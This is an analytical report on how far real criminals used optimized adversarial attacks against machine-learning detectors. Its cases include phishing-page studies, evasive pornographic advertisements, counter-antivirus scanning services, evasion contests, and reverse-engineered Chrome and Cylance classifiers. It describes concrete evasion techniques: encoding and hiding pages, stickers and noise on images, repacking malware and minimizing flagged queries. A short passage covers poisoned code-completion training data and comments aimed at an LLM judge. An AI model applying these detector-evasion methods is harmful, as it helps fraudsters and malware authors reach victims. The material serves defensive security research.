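Participants recognized 51% of the ordinary phishing pages and 63% of those from the July 2022 collection. When the researchers added random typing errors to a page, participants recognized it as phishing 85% of the time. Adding images at the foot of the page, making the password visible or changing the background made little difference, with recognition rates between 50% and 56%.

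It is uncertain whether the simple tricks lost phishers some of their victims, and so whether an invisible change would have helped them. Altered names and logos dominate the table above, but only 9% of the 594 participant comments that the researchers analyzed on these pages mentioned the logo. More complained about the text (22%) or the layout (18%). The ordinary pages also came from a different collection, published in 2018, and covered more brands. The July 2022 pages may simply have been worse copies. People who were looking for phishing still took them for genuine 37% of the time, so they were good enough to be useful to a criminal.

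### Pornographic advertisements on Chinese social media

The other search for optimized attacks was earlier and more direct. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied explicit images that advertisers posted on Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese forum site, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging service. Both sites ban such images, so the advertisers altered them to get past automatic filters while leaving enough visible to attract customers. Between March and August 2018, the researchers downloaded 4.04 million images from the most active forums and from comments on popular microblogs.

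To find the altered images, the researchers built a tool called Malèna, which works in four steps:

1. It converts each file to a standard format and splits animations into frames if the frames differ enough.
2. It looks for text or a QR code, because an advertisement has to tell customers where to go, and drops images that have neither.
3. It finds each person in the image and checks that region separately for explicit content, so that noise elsewhere in the picture matters less.
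4. It submits the explicit images to four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and keeps those that at least one of them misses.

On 500 images that the researchers had labeled by hand, Malèna found 85% of the altered advertisements, and 91% of the images it flagged were altered advertisements. Of the 4,353 images it flagged in the full collection, 48.9% contained added noise, 34.8% had something such as a sticker covering part of the body, 24.9% were rotated and 19.0% were blurred. Changed colors, overlaid textures and transparency were much rarer. At least 816 images combined three or more tricks.

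The tricks worked well against modern image classifiers. Yahoo's detector, the best of the four, caught 39.7% of the images, and 35.6% got past all four. These rates make the detectors look somewhat weaker than they are, because Malèna had already excluded any image that all four caught. But the researchers also applied five of the tricks to 250 ordinary pornographic images, at four settings each, and tested the results on Google's and Yahoo's detectors. A small amount of noise was enough to cause most of the drop in detection. Rotating a picture by 90 or 180 degrees had little effect, but rotating it diagonally made it much harder to detect. Tinting it green worked better than tinting it red, which is closer to the color of skin.

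Yuan, Tang and colleagues then searched all the images they had found for high-quality pictures with almost invisible changes that had evaded all four detectors. They found none, even when they included images without any advertising. This is more telling than it would be if every detector had been secret, because Yahoo had published its model in 2016. An advertiser could have computed gradients on that model and tried the resulting images on Baidu or Weibo as a transfer attack.

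The researchers also checked whether Malèna might have discarded the images they were looking for. They made 200 optimized examples with the Carlini-Wagner method, which uses gradients to find a very small change that causes a mistake. Yahoo's detector passed all 200 as harmless, but Malèna flagged 196. The researchers concluded that criminals probably relied on a fixed set of tricks rather than gradients.

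Yuan, Tang and colleagues had good evidence for this, but their search had two gaps. First, they required an image to evade all four detectors. An image optimized against one detector often fails against others, and an advertiser needed to beat only the filter on the site where the image would appear, so the researchers could have excluded optimized attacks that succeeded against only one. Second, they looked only for nearly invisible changes. An advertiser who didn't mind visible noise could have had a program choose it, and the researchers would have counted the image among the 2,130 with added noise. The test with 200 examples showed that Malèna would keep an optimized image, but not that a person reviewing the results would recognize it.

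The advertisers' methods suggest mass production. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of 1,325 images were variants of the same picture, with different combinations of noise, blur, stickers, transparency and gray. Elsewhere, 251 accounts posted one image 4,171 times. An advertiser who could reliably compute an image that evaded detection would need fewer attempts. The advertisers could also have used the variants as tests and kept the ones that got through, but the study does not show whether they did.

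### An upper bound on optimized attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues say that it is extremely difficult to tell an optimized example from an educated guess, and that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. They therefore do not claim to have proved that the 100 phishing pages came from guesswork. Later authors have been less careful. For example, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, summarize the result by saying that none of the inputs used any existing adversarial attack.

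A short calculation shows how far apart those two statements are. Suppose that a share p of all evasive pages are optimized attacks, and that a reviewer recognizes a share s of the optimized attacks they see. A page picked at random then has a chance ps of being an optimized attack that the reviewer recognizes. The chance of finding none in n random pages is

(1 − ps)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. If p were any higher, a search that came up empty would be an even less likely piece of luck. Solving for p gives

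p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s ≈ 3/(ns)

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians know the version with s = 1 as the rule of three.

The table shows the formula applied to the 100 phishing pages and to the roughly 1,550 pornographic advertisements that got past all four detectors. Only these advertisements could have met the researchers' criteria.

| Share of optimized attacks that reviewers recognize | Upper bound from 100 pages | Upper bound from 1,550 images |
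|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 30% | 2% |
| 3% | 100% | 6% |

If the reviewers recognized every optimized attack, the phishing sample would show that such attacks made up at most 3% of evasive pages. That upper limit rises to 30% if they recognized one in ten, and to 100% if they recognized only three in a hundred.

Neither study measured s, which probably differs a great deal between kinds of attack. Faint noise is hard to see in a screenshot, but the reviewers would have seen a clean-looking copy of a login page and wondered why the detector was uncertain about it. The table of phishing tricks has no entry for pages without a visible alteration, which is modest evidence that such pages were rare in the queue.

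An attacker could also have used a program to choose how much to blur, crop or stretch the logo based on the detector's answers. That would be an optimized attack, but the result would look just like manual editing, so s would be close to zero. The two searches are therefore fairly good evidence that attackers weren't using the invisible perturbations studied in the academic literature, but almost no evidence that they weren't automating the search among ordinary tricks.

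### Why the phishing sample was not random

The formula also assumes that the n cases are a random sample of evasive pages, but the 100 phishing pages came from one company, one month and the 40 most imitated sites. More seriously, they all came from the queue of uncertain cases. According to Draganovic and colleagues, a detector of this kind blocks pages that closely resemble a known brand, treats those with low scores as harmless, and sends only the ones in between to an analyst.

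A fully successful attack would lower the score enough for the page to count as harmless, so the analysts would never see it. Standard gradient methods aim for this kind of confident mistake. Partial failures would be more likely to appear in the queue, such as a transfer attack that worked on the attacker's substitute model but only partly worked on the real one. Transfer attacks are unreliable, so a phisher who used them regularly would probably have left some failures there. The apparent absence of such failures is some evidence against regular use, but it gives no numerical bound on the attacks that succeeded.

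The two reviewers also picked the 100 pages because they looked like possible adversarial examples, which biases the sample in the opposite direction. If the reviewers were at all able to recognize optimized attacks, these would have been more common in the sample than in the whole queue.

The July 2022 date is a smaller problem. It falls just after the pre-2022 period, but optimized phishing pages are unlikely to have been common in 2021 and then disappeared within months. The advertisements from 2018 fall well within the period. They weren't a random sample either, since the researchers chose busy forums and popular accounts, but they didn't come from a queue of uncertain cases. The images were public, so they had got past the sites' filters at least for a while.

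### Attacks that nobody sees or reports

An attack that fools a detector completely may leave no alert to investigate, so any search for optimized attacks could miss some. How serious this problem is depends on what the attacker wants. A phisher needs victims, and victims complain to their bank or report the page. A pornographic advertisement is useless unless people can see it. Most large-scale evasion like this therefore comes to light eventually, even without an alert. A spy who needs to get one malicious file onto one computer has much less reason to fear discovery.

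However, discovering an attack does not usually reveal how it evaded the detector. When a victim reports a phishing page, the company adds the page's address to a blocklist. Unless somebody examines why the detector missed the page, an optimized attack looks like any other miss.

Companies that do learn the method may not publish it. A security vendor that describes a successful evasion tells its customers that the product failed and tells other criminals what works. In the user study by Draganovic and colleagues, a non-disclosure agreement kept the researchers from giving further details of the detector or saying how the phishing pages had affected the company's customers. But a vendor that caught criminals using gradients could use the case in its marketing, and companies have published plenty of accounts of cruder attacks. Secrecy can explain why particular cases are missing from the public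 record, but it explains less convincingly why none of so many competing companies has reported one.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the public AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These counts are weak evidence about how often attacks happen, since a report exists only if someone noticed the failure and thought it worth recording. Keyword searches also miss reports written in plainer language. A journalist writing about a man who fooled a face scanner with a wig might not use the word "evasion".

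The cases in MITRE's catalog, ATLAS, are more detailed but not much more numerous. Eykholt and colleagues discuss four that involve evasion or could have led to it. Researchers carried out three of them, and criminals carried out the fourth, the Chinese tax fraud. The fraudsters used a modified phone to feed deepfakes directly into the face recognition app, bypassing the camera. The app seems to have allowed unlimited attempts, and Eykholt and colleagues describe the attack as closer to brute force. If the fraudsters retried until a video passed, that would be probing by hand, but it is not evidence of an algorithm that learned from each failure.

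### Tracing an attack after the fact

Forensic methods could in principle help investigators recognize a larger share of optimized attacks, but so far they work best when the defender holds the evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues point to two 2022 papers by Shawn Shan and colleagues. One traces a poisoned model's mistakes back to the training data that caused them. The other protects companies whose models have leaked, by recognizing adversarial examples computed on the leaked copy.

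Tracing poisoned data has since become more robust. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presents CodeTracer, which searches a code-completion model's training files for the source when the model suggests malicious code. It splits every file into individual functions and scores the file by its most similar function, so an attacker can't hide malicious code by surrounding it with harmless code. In tests, attackers who knew exactly how the method worked tried both this padding and misleading comments addressed to the language model that judges the files. CodeTracer still missed almost none of the poisoned samples, while competing methods missed many and in some cases nearly all.

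None of this would settle how a phisher made a page in July 2022. A poisoner has to leave material in the defender's training data, where an investigator can look for it, but an evader leaves only the finished input. If the attacker computed that input on a private substitute model, the substitute and the failed attempts stay on the attacker's computer. Apruzzese and colleagues have published screenshots of all 100 phishing pages, so anyone could look for pixel patterns that ordinary blurring would not produce. But a screenshot doesn't contain the page's code, and resizing or compressing an image can destroy faint noise.

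The detector's logs are a more promising source if the attacker searched by sending queries to the real system. Automated methods make many small changes to the same input, so their queries resemble one another far more than normal traffic does. Eykholt and colleagues ran 100 trials of a search without gradients against a small image classifier, and it needed about 63 queries on average. When they added a monitor that compared each query with the last 50, in 76 trials it caught the attacker before the attack succeeded. An attacker could escape the monitor by sending enough unrelated images in between, but that would take many more queries. Companies that keep query logs could look for these similarities in old traffic. Neither the phishing study nor *Stealthy Porn* included a search of this kind.

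### What practitioners said, and what Gartner predicted

Apruzzese and colleagues also summarize several surveys and interview studies of people who work with machine learning systems. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft questioned 28 companies about attacks on machine learning. Most participants did not know how to respond, and their main worry was poisoning. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about defenses, and the general reaction was "Why do so?" Bieringer and colleagues found the same year that a third of the developers they interviewed felt insecure about such attacks, although most lacked the understanding to protect their systems.

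These answers fit the view that optimized attacks were rare, since people who were repeatedly attacked this way would presumably have asked for defenses. But the answers are better evidence of what practitioners worried about than of what had happened to them, because a developer who has never thought about adversarial examples will not recognize one in a log of misclassified inputs. Analysts who sort through spam and phishing every day are more likely to recognize one, and the July 2022 study is valuable partly because it used cases from their queue. The companies' concern about poisoning was also reasonable, since poisoning had already affected Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Gmail's spam reports.

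Apruzzese and colleagues quote a 2020 forecast by the research firm Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks by 2022 would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Nothing in the public record comes close to that share. The AI Incident Database returned eight results for the two keywords, while the Anti-Phishing Working Group collected 15.7 million phishing addresses between July 2021 and July 2023. If 30% of evasive phishing pages had been optimized attacks, a random sample of 100 would have contained about 30. Even reviewers who recognized only one in ten of those attacks would have had a 95% chance of spotting at least one.

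The forecast is hard to score because people also quote it with "AI cyberattacks" in place of "cyberattacks". If that means attacks on AI systems, the prediction is much weaker, since poisoning, model theft and adversarial examples are among the main ways to attack such a system. It could also easily come true without any optimized attacks, because a phisher's blurred logo can count as an adversarial example, and a few common tricks like that could account for the whole 30%.

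## How much could attackers learn by testing against the detector?

Attackers who can test variants against a detector need less luck and less prior knowledge. How much this helps depends on whether the detector returns a score, a yes-or-no answer, a block days later, or nothing. Laboratory attacks usually assume an immediate answer, but criminals facing a live service often didn't get one, and some paid for a substitute.

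### Scores, verdicts and delays

Suppose a filter blocks an advertiser's picture but passes a heavily altered version of it. The advertiser can blend the two in a thousand small steps and wants the passing blend that is closest to the original.

If the filter returns a score, each test shows how far a blend is from the threshold. When the score changes steadily, two tests are enough to estimate where it crosses the threshold. If the filter returns only a yes or no, the advertiser can test the middle blend, discard the half of the range that can't contain the crossing, and repeat. Ten tests narrow a thousand steps to about one.

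Delayed answers slow this kind of search because each test depends on the result of the last. If each answer takes a day, ten tests take ten days. The advertiser could instead submit all thousand blends at once and get the results the next day, but a thousand nearly identical uploads are easy to notice. If no answer comes back at all, the advertiser can't search this way and has to rely on knowledge of the trade or on tests against another detector.

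Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if its ordinary users may not learn whether anything happened, when, or why. The commercial phishing detector they studied in July 2022 was one such system. To learn its verdict, a phisher would have had to subscribe to the company's product, visit the phishing page, and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist. Phishers had little feedback to guide them, so it is not surprising that the July 2022 pages looked like guesswork. Feedback is also limited on Facebook, where a blocked spammer usually can't tell which of several layers of defense was responsible.

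### Ten thousand copies of one message

In 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed how a program could learn from a spam filter's slow yes-or-no answers. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter to identify the words that helped messages reach the inbox.

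Peters (2004) explained to the Python mailing list, in *spam classification breaker*, that the feedback came from hidden images called web bugs. These are a poor signal because, as Wittel and Wu point out in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, a web bug proves only that something accessed the message. A missing signal is also ambiguous, because the recipient may have deleted the message unread. But the scheme could tolerate noisy and delayed feedback, because no copy depended on another's result and the evil filter averaged over thousands of copies.

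The words it found included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". Peters guessed that Graham-Cumming had once stayed at a Marriott in Berkshire for a conference, and noted that neither word would have helped a message reach his own inbox. A spammer would have had to send thousands of messages to learn the vocabulary of one potential customer. Wittel and Wu thought this was impractical, but possibly useful against a large group sharing a filter.

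Spammers could also find personal words more easily, without any testing. Graham-Cumming (2004), replying in the *spam classification breaker* thread, reported looking at uncommon words near his email address on public pages. His filter treated about 40% of them as purely legitimate. This worked less well than feedback, but spammers' software already visited such pages to collect addresses. Peters had seen a version of this method in real spam, though very rarely, in which the spammer replied to the target's mailing list post and left the original text in place. He doubted that this sold much, because people who open a reply and find an advertisement are more likely to be angry than to buy.

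### The cost of being flagged

Academic papers usually measure the cost of a query attack by the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for a live service. A social network doesn't mind if someone uploads a thousand holiday photographs, but it may suspend an account after a handful of pornographic ones. They propose this cost instead:

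cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number the detector classifies as bad, c₀ is the small cost of any query, and c_flagged is the much larger cost of a flagged one.

Debenedetti and colleagues ran five standard attacks on an image classifier and counted a query as flagged if the classifier put it in the class the attacker wanted to escape. The classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries. The most efficient attack, RayS, made 328 queries in a typical run, and 244 of them were flagged.

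An attacker can get fewer queries flagged by making more queries that pass. The method comes from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. Similarly, the advertiser with a thousand blends can start from the altered picture that passes and move toward the original one step at a time, stopping at the first block. If two blocks are acceptable, the advertiser can take steps of about 32 until the first block, then search the last interval one step at a time.

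| How the advertiser searches 1,000 blends | Tests | Flagged tests |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the range | 10 | about 5 |
| Large steps, then single steps | up to about 63 | 2 |
| Single steps only | up to 1,000 | 1 |

Debenedetti and colleagues built this idea into RayS and tested the original and modified versions on a commercial detector of explicit images. They counted the queries needed to get the typical change down to about an eighth of the pixel range, which is visible but leaves the picture explicit. The original needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the modified version needed 311, of which only 79 were flagged. Meta bans an account from posting for one day after seven violations. If every account stopped at seven, the original attack would use up about 25 accounts and the modified one about 12.

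These account counts are estimates based on published rules. The researchers attacked a service for checking explicit images, which had no reason to punish anyone for submitting them. A social network would also look for automated uploads and fake accounts, which would make the attack harder. The method suits only some attacks. For attacks that minimize straight-line distance instead of the largest change to a pixel, minimizing flagged queries required 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total, which the researchers consider probably impractical.

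Some criminals could nevertheless have used twelve accounts to run a query attack for one picture. One pornographic advertisement on Chinese sites in 2018 came from 251 accounts. The risk of being flagged therefore can't fully explain why researchers found no nearly invisible changes in these advertisers' pictures.

### Scanners that told nobody

Malware authors face a further risk when they test in public. VirusTotal, a legitimate website, scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines. It also keeps every file, according to heise's *Operation Endgame*, so an author who tests new malware there gives the sample to the people trying to detect it. Criminals therefore paid for scanning services that did not share the files. In the cost formula, these services added a small fee for each query but reduced the cost of being flagged to almost nothing.

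The best-documented counter antivirus service is Scan4You, which Ruslans Bondars ran from Latvia from at least 2009 until 2016. Customers uploaded files anonymously to find out whether antivirus software would detect them, and Scan4You promised to share nothing with the antivirus industry. It had at least thousands of users and was the largest service of its kind at its height, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service*. A jury convicted Bondars on three counts in May 2018. The court sentenced him to 14 years and found a loss of $20.5 billion, according to the department's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years*.

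That loss came from what customers did with their malware. One customer tested a program that thieves later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from shops across the United States. Another used the service while developing Citadel, which infected more than 11 million computers. Both cases show serious criminals checking their malware against detectors before an attack, though neither shows that the malware would have failed without the tests.

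Citadel's developer also built Scan4You into the Citadel toolkit through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, so users could scan their malware without visiting the website. An automated search needs this kind of connection, but the Justice Department doesn't describe any software that used the results of one scan to decide what to change for the next. A user could have run a scan, seen that three products flagged the file, and tried another packer by hand.

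AVCheck offered a similar service until May 2025, when Dutch, American and Finnish authorities took it offline. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls it one of the largest of its kind and links it to two "crypting" services, Cryptor.biz and Crypt.guru, which disguised malware. A customer could have malware disguised by a crypting service, test it on AVCheck, and go back for another disguise if it was detected. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that authorities seized four domains on 27 May, after investigators had made undercover purchases and found links to known ransomware groups.

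The evidence on Scan4You is stronger than the American allegations about the 2025 seizures, because a jury heard it and the service operated entirely before 2022. The allegations come from an affidavit. Together, the cases show that thousands of malware authors paid to test their files rather than just guessing whether they would be detected. They tested against whole antivirus products, which may recognize a file from a fixed signature as well as from a learned model, so many of these tests may have had nothing to do with machine learning.

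### Ten pages, seven detectors and 42 days

The 2021 anti-phishing contest gives the clearest view of how people use feedback, because some contestants published their methods. The rules are in *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) by CUJO AI, the security company that wrote them as an organizer. Contestants could submit any page to seven detectors, which each returned a probability of phishing. To get one of the ten invented phishing pages past a detector, they had to bring that probability below 0.1 while keeping a screenshot of the page identical. Each success against one detector earned a point, for a maximum of 70, and ties went to the contestant with fewer queries. Submitting all ten pages for judging used 70 queries.

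CUJO AI made the seven related detectors progressively harder to evade by limiting how much extreme values of more and more features could affect the result. The organizers' testers, who knew something about the system, needed about 5,000 queries for a perfect score.

Nine contestants took part between 6 August and 17 September, and four scored 70. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained their submission dates.

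| Contestant | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two data scientists from Kaspersky | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| Unnamed | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| Ryan Reeves, working alone | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| Unnamed, probably automated | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Reeves encoded each phishing page, hid it inside a harmless one, and used JavaScript to restore the phishing page in the browser. To find a harmless page, he went down a list of the world's most popular websites, testing each until Adobe's home page got past all seven detectors. He then combined the two pages bit by bit, checking that everything still worked.

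The pair from Kaspersky, a security company, used their queries more like experimenters. Kaspersky reports that they first submitted ordinary pages, such as Wikipedia's, and found that four of the detectors rated even those as suspicious. The detectors responded so quickly that they probably read the raw code without displaying the page. Adding hidden Wikipedia text to a phishing page got it past three detectors, and encoding the page as numbers got it past four. To test whether the decoding script was triggering the remaining three, the pair submitted an empty page that contained only the script. The scores were low, which ruled out that explanation.

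They next guessed that the detectors looked at the mix of characters, so they scattered the encoded page among verses from the Bible. Nine of the ten pages passed everything. The tenth was too large, which they fixed in the last hours of the contest by switching to a more compact encoding. They had also noticed that the last three detectors often gave the same score, so they saved queries by not testing on all of them.

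Reeves used nearly twice as many queries as the Kaspersky pair, and the unnamed contestant in fourth place used 31 times as many as the pair. But Reeves worked alone and finished in 12 days, while the pair took 42, which is 12 person-days against 84. This comparison is rough because the organizers' log shows only submissions, not individual queries or hours of work, and the pair may have done most of their work after day 31. If a script sent the 9,982 queries, they may have taken less human effort than any of the other solutions.

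The rules also made queries artificially scarce. Kaspersky's pair had considered training copies of the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea after seeing on the public leaderboard that someone had finished with 343. From day 12, everyone could see that a perfect score was possible and that they needed fewer than 608 queries to beat it. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two lowest totals would probably not have happened without Reeves's result. The leaderboard gave competitors feedback that the query counts don't include.

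Nor did queries guarantee success. The contestant in last place used 110,222 of them and scored three points.

What the contestants learned became less useful once the organizers retrained their detectors, but a modest change to the old method restored much of its effect. The 2022 contest used eight retrained detectors. Gao, Ampel and Samtani (2024, *Evading Anti-Phishing Models*) tried the previous year's trick against them and got 20 points out of 80. They then dropped the JavaScript and laid the phishing page over a harmless one, so that visitors saw only the fake. After comparing the scores with ten different harmless pages underneath, they chose Pinterest's and finished third with 46 points.

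### Hiding a program inside another program

The same organizers ran a malware contest in 2020 in which simple methods beat every detector. Contestants had to disguise 50 malicious programs without breaking them. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that about 60 people registered, five got past at least one of the three detectors with working malware, and all of them together used only 5,654 scans. Ties again went to the contestant who used fewer queries, and the organizers noticed that people submitted more cautiously as a result.

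Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin got all 50 programs past all three detectors by hiding the malicious code inside another program. They first scrambled the code with a simple cipher, then got past the last detector by switching to Base64, an encoding that turns data into ordinary letters and digits. They also added many unused functions, as the organizers had suggested. A team at the Technical University of Braunschweig had built one of the three detectors with a defense against attackers who learn from repeated queries. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, that detector stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted.

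Ceschin and Botacin had advantages that a criminal wouldn't normally have. Every contestant had a copy of one detector, and the two had written another themselves, so only the Braunschweig detector was unknown to them. Their method was also much less effective against real products. When CUJO AI's organizer ran ten of the original programs through VirusTotal, an average of 79% of the engines detected them. Disguising the programs reduced detection to 62%, while packing the originals with WinRAR, an ordinary compression program, reduced it to 53%.

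Kaspersky's malware team tried the academic approach in the 2021 contest. The team trained its own neural network on a public collection of files, used the network's gradients to work out which features to change, and added data to the malware to change them. The altered files evaded the team's own models, including some with quite different designs. Five of the six contest detectors still caught the files, and the sixth was so weak that almost any change was enough to evade it. The team did better when it tested which parts of a file affected each detector's verdict and replaced those with parts from a harmless Windows program. This would have put them second, but some of the altered files no longer behaved correctly, and the team came sixth.

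### Is probing a form of optimization?

There is a good case that it is. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves note that finding a suitable change to an input can be expressed as an optimization problem, and nothing in that description requires a computer. The mathematics of query attacks also resembles what patient probers do. HopSkipJump, one of the attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, starts from an input right at the detector's threshold. It tries n random changes r₁ to rₙ and combines the answers into a direction:

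δ = (z₁r₁ + z₂r₂ + … + zₙrₙ) / n

where zᵢ is +1 if the input passes with change rᵢ and −1 if the detector flags it. The result δ is an estimate of the gradient, made entirely from yes-or-no answers. If each change is a set of added words, the formula favors words from messages that got through and penalizes words from messages that didn't. Graham-Cumming's evil filter did much the same, and so, less precisely, does a spammer who keeps a list of words that seem to work.

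Battista Biggio, a leading researcher on adversarial examples, discussed these attacks in 2022 with staff at Sophos, who had said the attacks weren't their main concern. He agreed that norm limits weren't much use for malware, but thought that attackers without access to the model could still find blind spots in complex products by optimizing over combinations of realistic edits. On this view, searching systematically matters more than the sophistication of the edits, which can be as crude as a blurred logo.

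The objection is that almost any effort to improve something can be described as optimization, including a phisher's second attempt at blurring a logo. If that counts, the claim that attackers don't optimize is false by definition and tells defenders nothing. The Kaspersky pair's approach to the phishing pages also differed from an algorithm's in more than speed. They designed a test to find out why the detectors flagged the pages, and the answer led them to a trick that worked on all ten. The HopSkipJump algorithm does not use explanations and has to start again with each new input.

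Some cases fall in between. Reeves went down a list of websites until one passed, and Gao and colleagues picked the best of ten. A short script could carry out either procedure, although Gao and colleagues called their changes manual and recommended automating them.

The practical solution is to keep the narrower meaning of "optimized", which excludes probing by hand. The evidence from Scan4You and AVCheck then doesn't contradict the slogan that real attackers don't compute gradients. The broader claim that attackers before 2022 didn't optimize is much less certain, because with thousands of paying users and an API built into a malware toolkit, someone had probably automated the cycle of disguising malware and scanning it.

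Even so, the easiest way to automate it involves very little optimization. A program can repack the malware with a new random key, scan it, and repeat until no product detects it. The scan results determine when the program stops, but they don't guide what it tries next. If one version in twenty evades detection, this takes twenty scans on average.

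## Where did optimized attacks work on deployed systems?

Optimized attacks have worked on widely used defenses, including Google Chrome's phishing filter and Gmail's malware scanner. Almost all of these attacks were tests by researchers rather than real incidents. Some of the best-known examples also involved much less optimization than their reputation suggests.

### The phishing filter inside Chrome

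Many commercial detectors run on a company's servers, where an attacker can only send inputs and observe the results. But Chrome's phishing filter runs on the user's own computer, so that it can check pages too new for Google's list of known phishing addresses. Anyone who installs the browser therefore has a copy of the filter. In 2016, when Chrome had over a billion users, Liang, Su and colleagues explained in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* how they had reverse-engineered this copy.

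The filter consisted of 2,130 scoring rules. Apart from a constant, each rule combined between one and four features of a page, such as whether it has a password field or contains a certain phrase. The filter computed

L = W₁ + Σ WᵢVᵢ

score = e^L / (1 + e^L)

where Wᵢ is the weight of rule i, Vᵢ is the product of the values of its features, and the sum runs over rules 2 to 2,130. A page counted as phishing if its score was at least 0.5, which is the same as L being at least 0. This is close to the weighted sum in the small spam filter above. The difference is that a rule with several features has no effect unless the page has all of them.

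Liang and colleagues could read the weights from the computer's memory while Chrome was running. To protect the features, Google had stored only their hashes, which nobody can directly turn back into text, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether the result matches. The researchers guessed with lists of web addresses, texts in seven languages and short combinations of letters. The texts alone took 8.8 hours to process and revealed about two thirds of the words and phrases that the filter looked for. In all, they recovered 1,807 rules completely (84.8%) and another 196 in part.

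They then altered 100 recent phishing pages, either by adding features that lowered the score or by removing features that raised it. To add features, they sorted the single-feature rules by weight and took features from the top of the list. For many pages, one addition was enough. Removing features was harder, because a feature that raised the score could also be part of a rule that lowered it. A script therefore removed features and recomputed the score until it found a combination that worked, which never took more than five removals. With either method, all 100 pages got past the latest version of Chrome.

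Adding six phrases to a fake Chase Bank login page, for example, reduced its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. L fell from 6.57 to −0.95, or about 1.25 per phrase. A phisher can hide the added text from the victim with invisible ink, an old spammers' trick. Google's engineers had expected phishers to struggle with this kind of disguise, because they thought a page that could pass the filter as legitimate would no longer look like the bank's.

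The removal script was an automated search (level 4). It ran on a private copy, so nobody could notice the failed attempts. To add features, the researchers needed only a sorted list. However, the weight of a single-feature rule is also an entry in the gradient of L, so they were using gradients without having to calculate them. They said they did not need a sophisticated algorithm once they knew the rules. Reverse engineering was the hard part, and they left some details out of the paper so that phishers could not repeat it. They report no criminal use of the method.

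### A neural network that nobody could interpret

Liang and colleagues proposed replacing the rules with a deep neural network. They reasoned that people can't interpret the features inside such a network, so an attacker who extracted it still wouldn't know what to change on the page.

Google later added a neural network to Chrome alongside the old filter, and another team from the same university, again including Bin Liang, defeated it. An attacker can use the network's gradient to get the information that was supposed to be out of reach, even if no one understands the network's inner layers.

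The new classifier takes a screenshot of the page, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels and computes one score for harmless pages and 18 for types of phishing. Chrome stores the classifier in a compact format that doesn't support gradients, so Miao, Feng and colleagues first rebuilt it in one that does (*A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, 2023). Their program then looked for pixels that strongly affected the scores but were unlikely to catch a person's eye. It changed these to raise the harmless score relative to the highest phishing score. Finally, it computed how to alter the full-size page so that the changes would survive the shrinking.

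All 135 phishing pages in the test got past the network. Altering a page took an average of 10.7 minutes on an ordinary processor. The gradient attack took less than a minute and a half of that, and scaling the changes back up took most of the rest. The researchers also asked 23 computer science students to point out altered areas. The students did so correctly for 34.0% of the altered pages but also reported alterations on 33.1% of the originals, so they were probably doing little better than guessing.

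This is a level 5 attack on a product with billions of users, and the cost per page was low, but it was an exercise on a private web server. It may also have been easy to stop. After Miao and colleagues retrained the network on 50 of the altered pages, it detected the other 85, and smoothing the screenshots restored detection for 68.1% of all the pages. But they tested these defenses only on pages they had already made, and didn't rerun the attack on the improved network, as a determined phisher would.

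### One list of strings for almost any malware

Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber announced that they could get most malware past it by adding text to the end of the file.

Skylight's researchers had studied the engine and model of Cylance's product and noticed a strong bias toward one video game. Cylance had built in a way to recognize approved software to avoid false alarms, and strings from the game's files triggered it. A copy of Skylight's post in the AI Incident Database describes the goal as a "universal bypass", meaning one change that works for any file. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the strings worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and close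 to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The analysis, bypass and blog post took about a week in total.

The success rate is disputed. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported rate of about 85% and Cylance's own test result of 50%. Even the lower figure is high for a method that requires no knowledge of the malware. The CERT Coordination Center warned that unsophisticated attackers could use the method on any program they had, without rewriting it.

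Ashkenazy and Zini did not warn Cylance before publishing, because they didn't regard the bypass as a software vulnerability. Cylance distributed a fix three days later. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop those particular strings but thought attackers could almost certainly exploit the model's remaining features with similar tricks.

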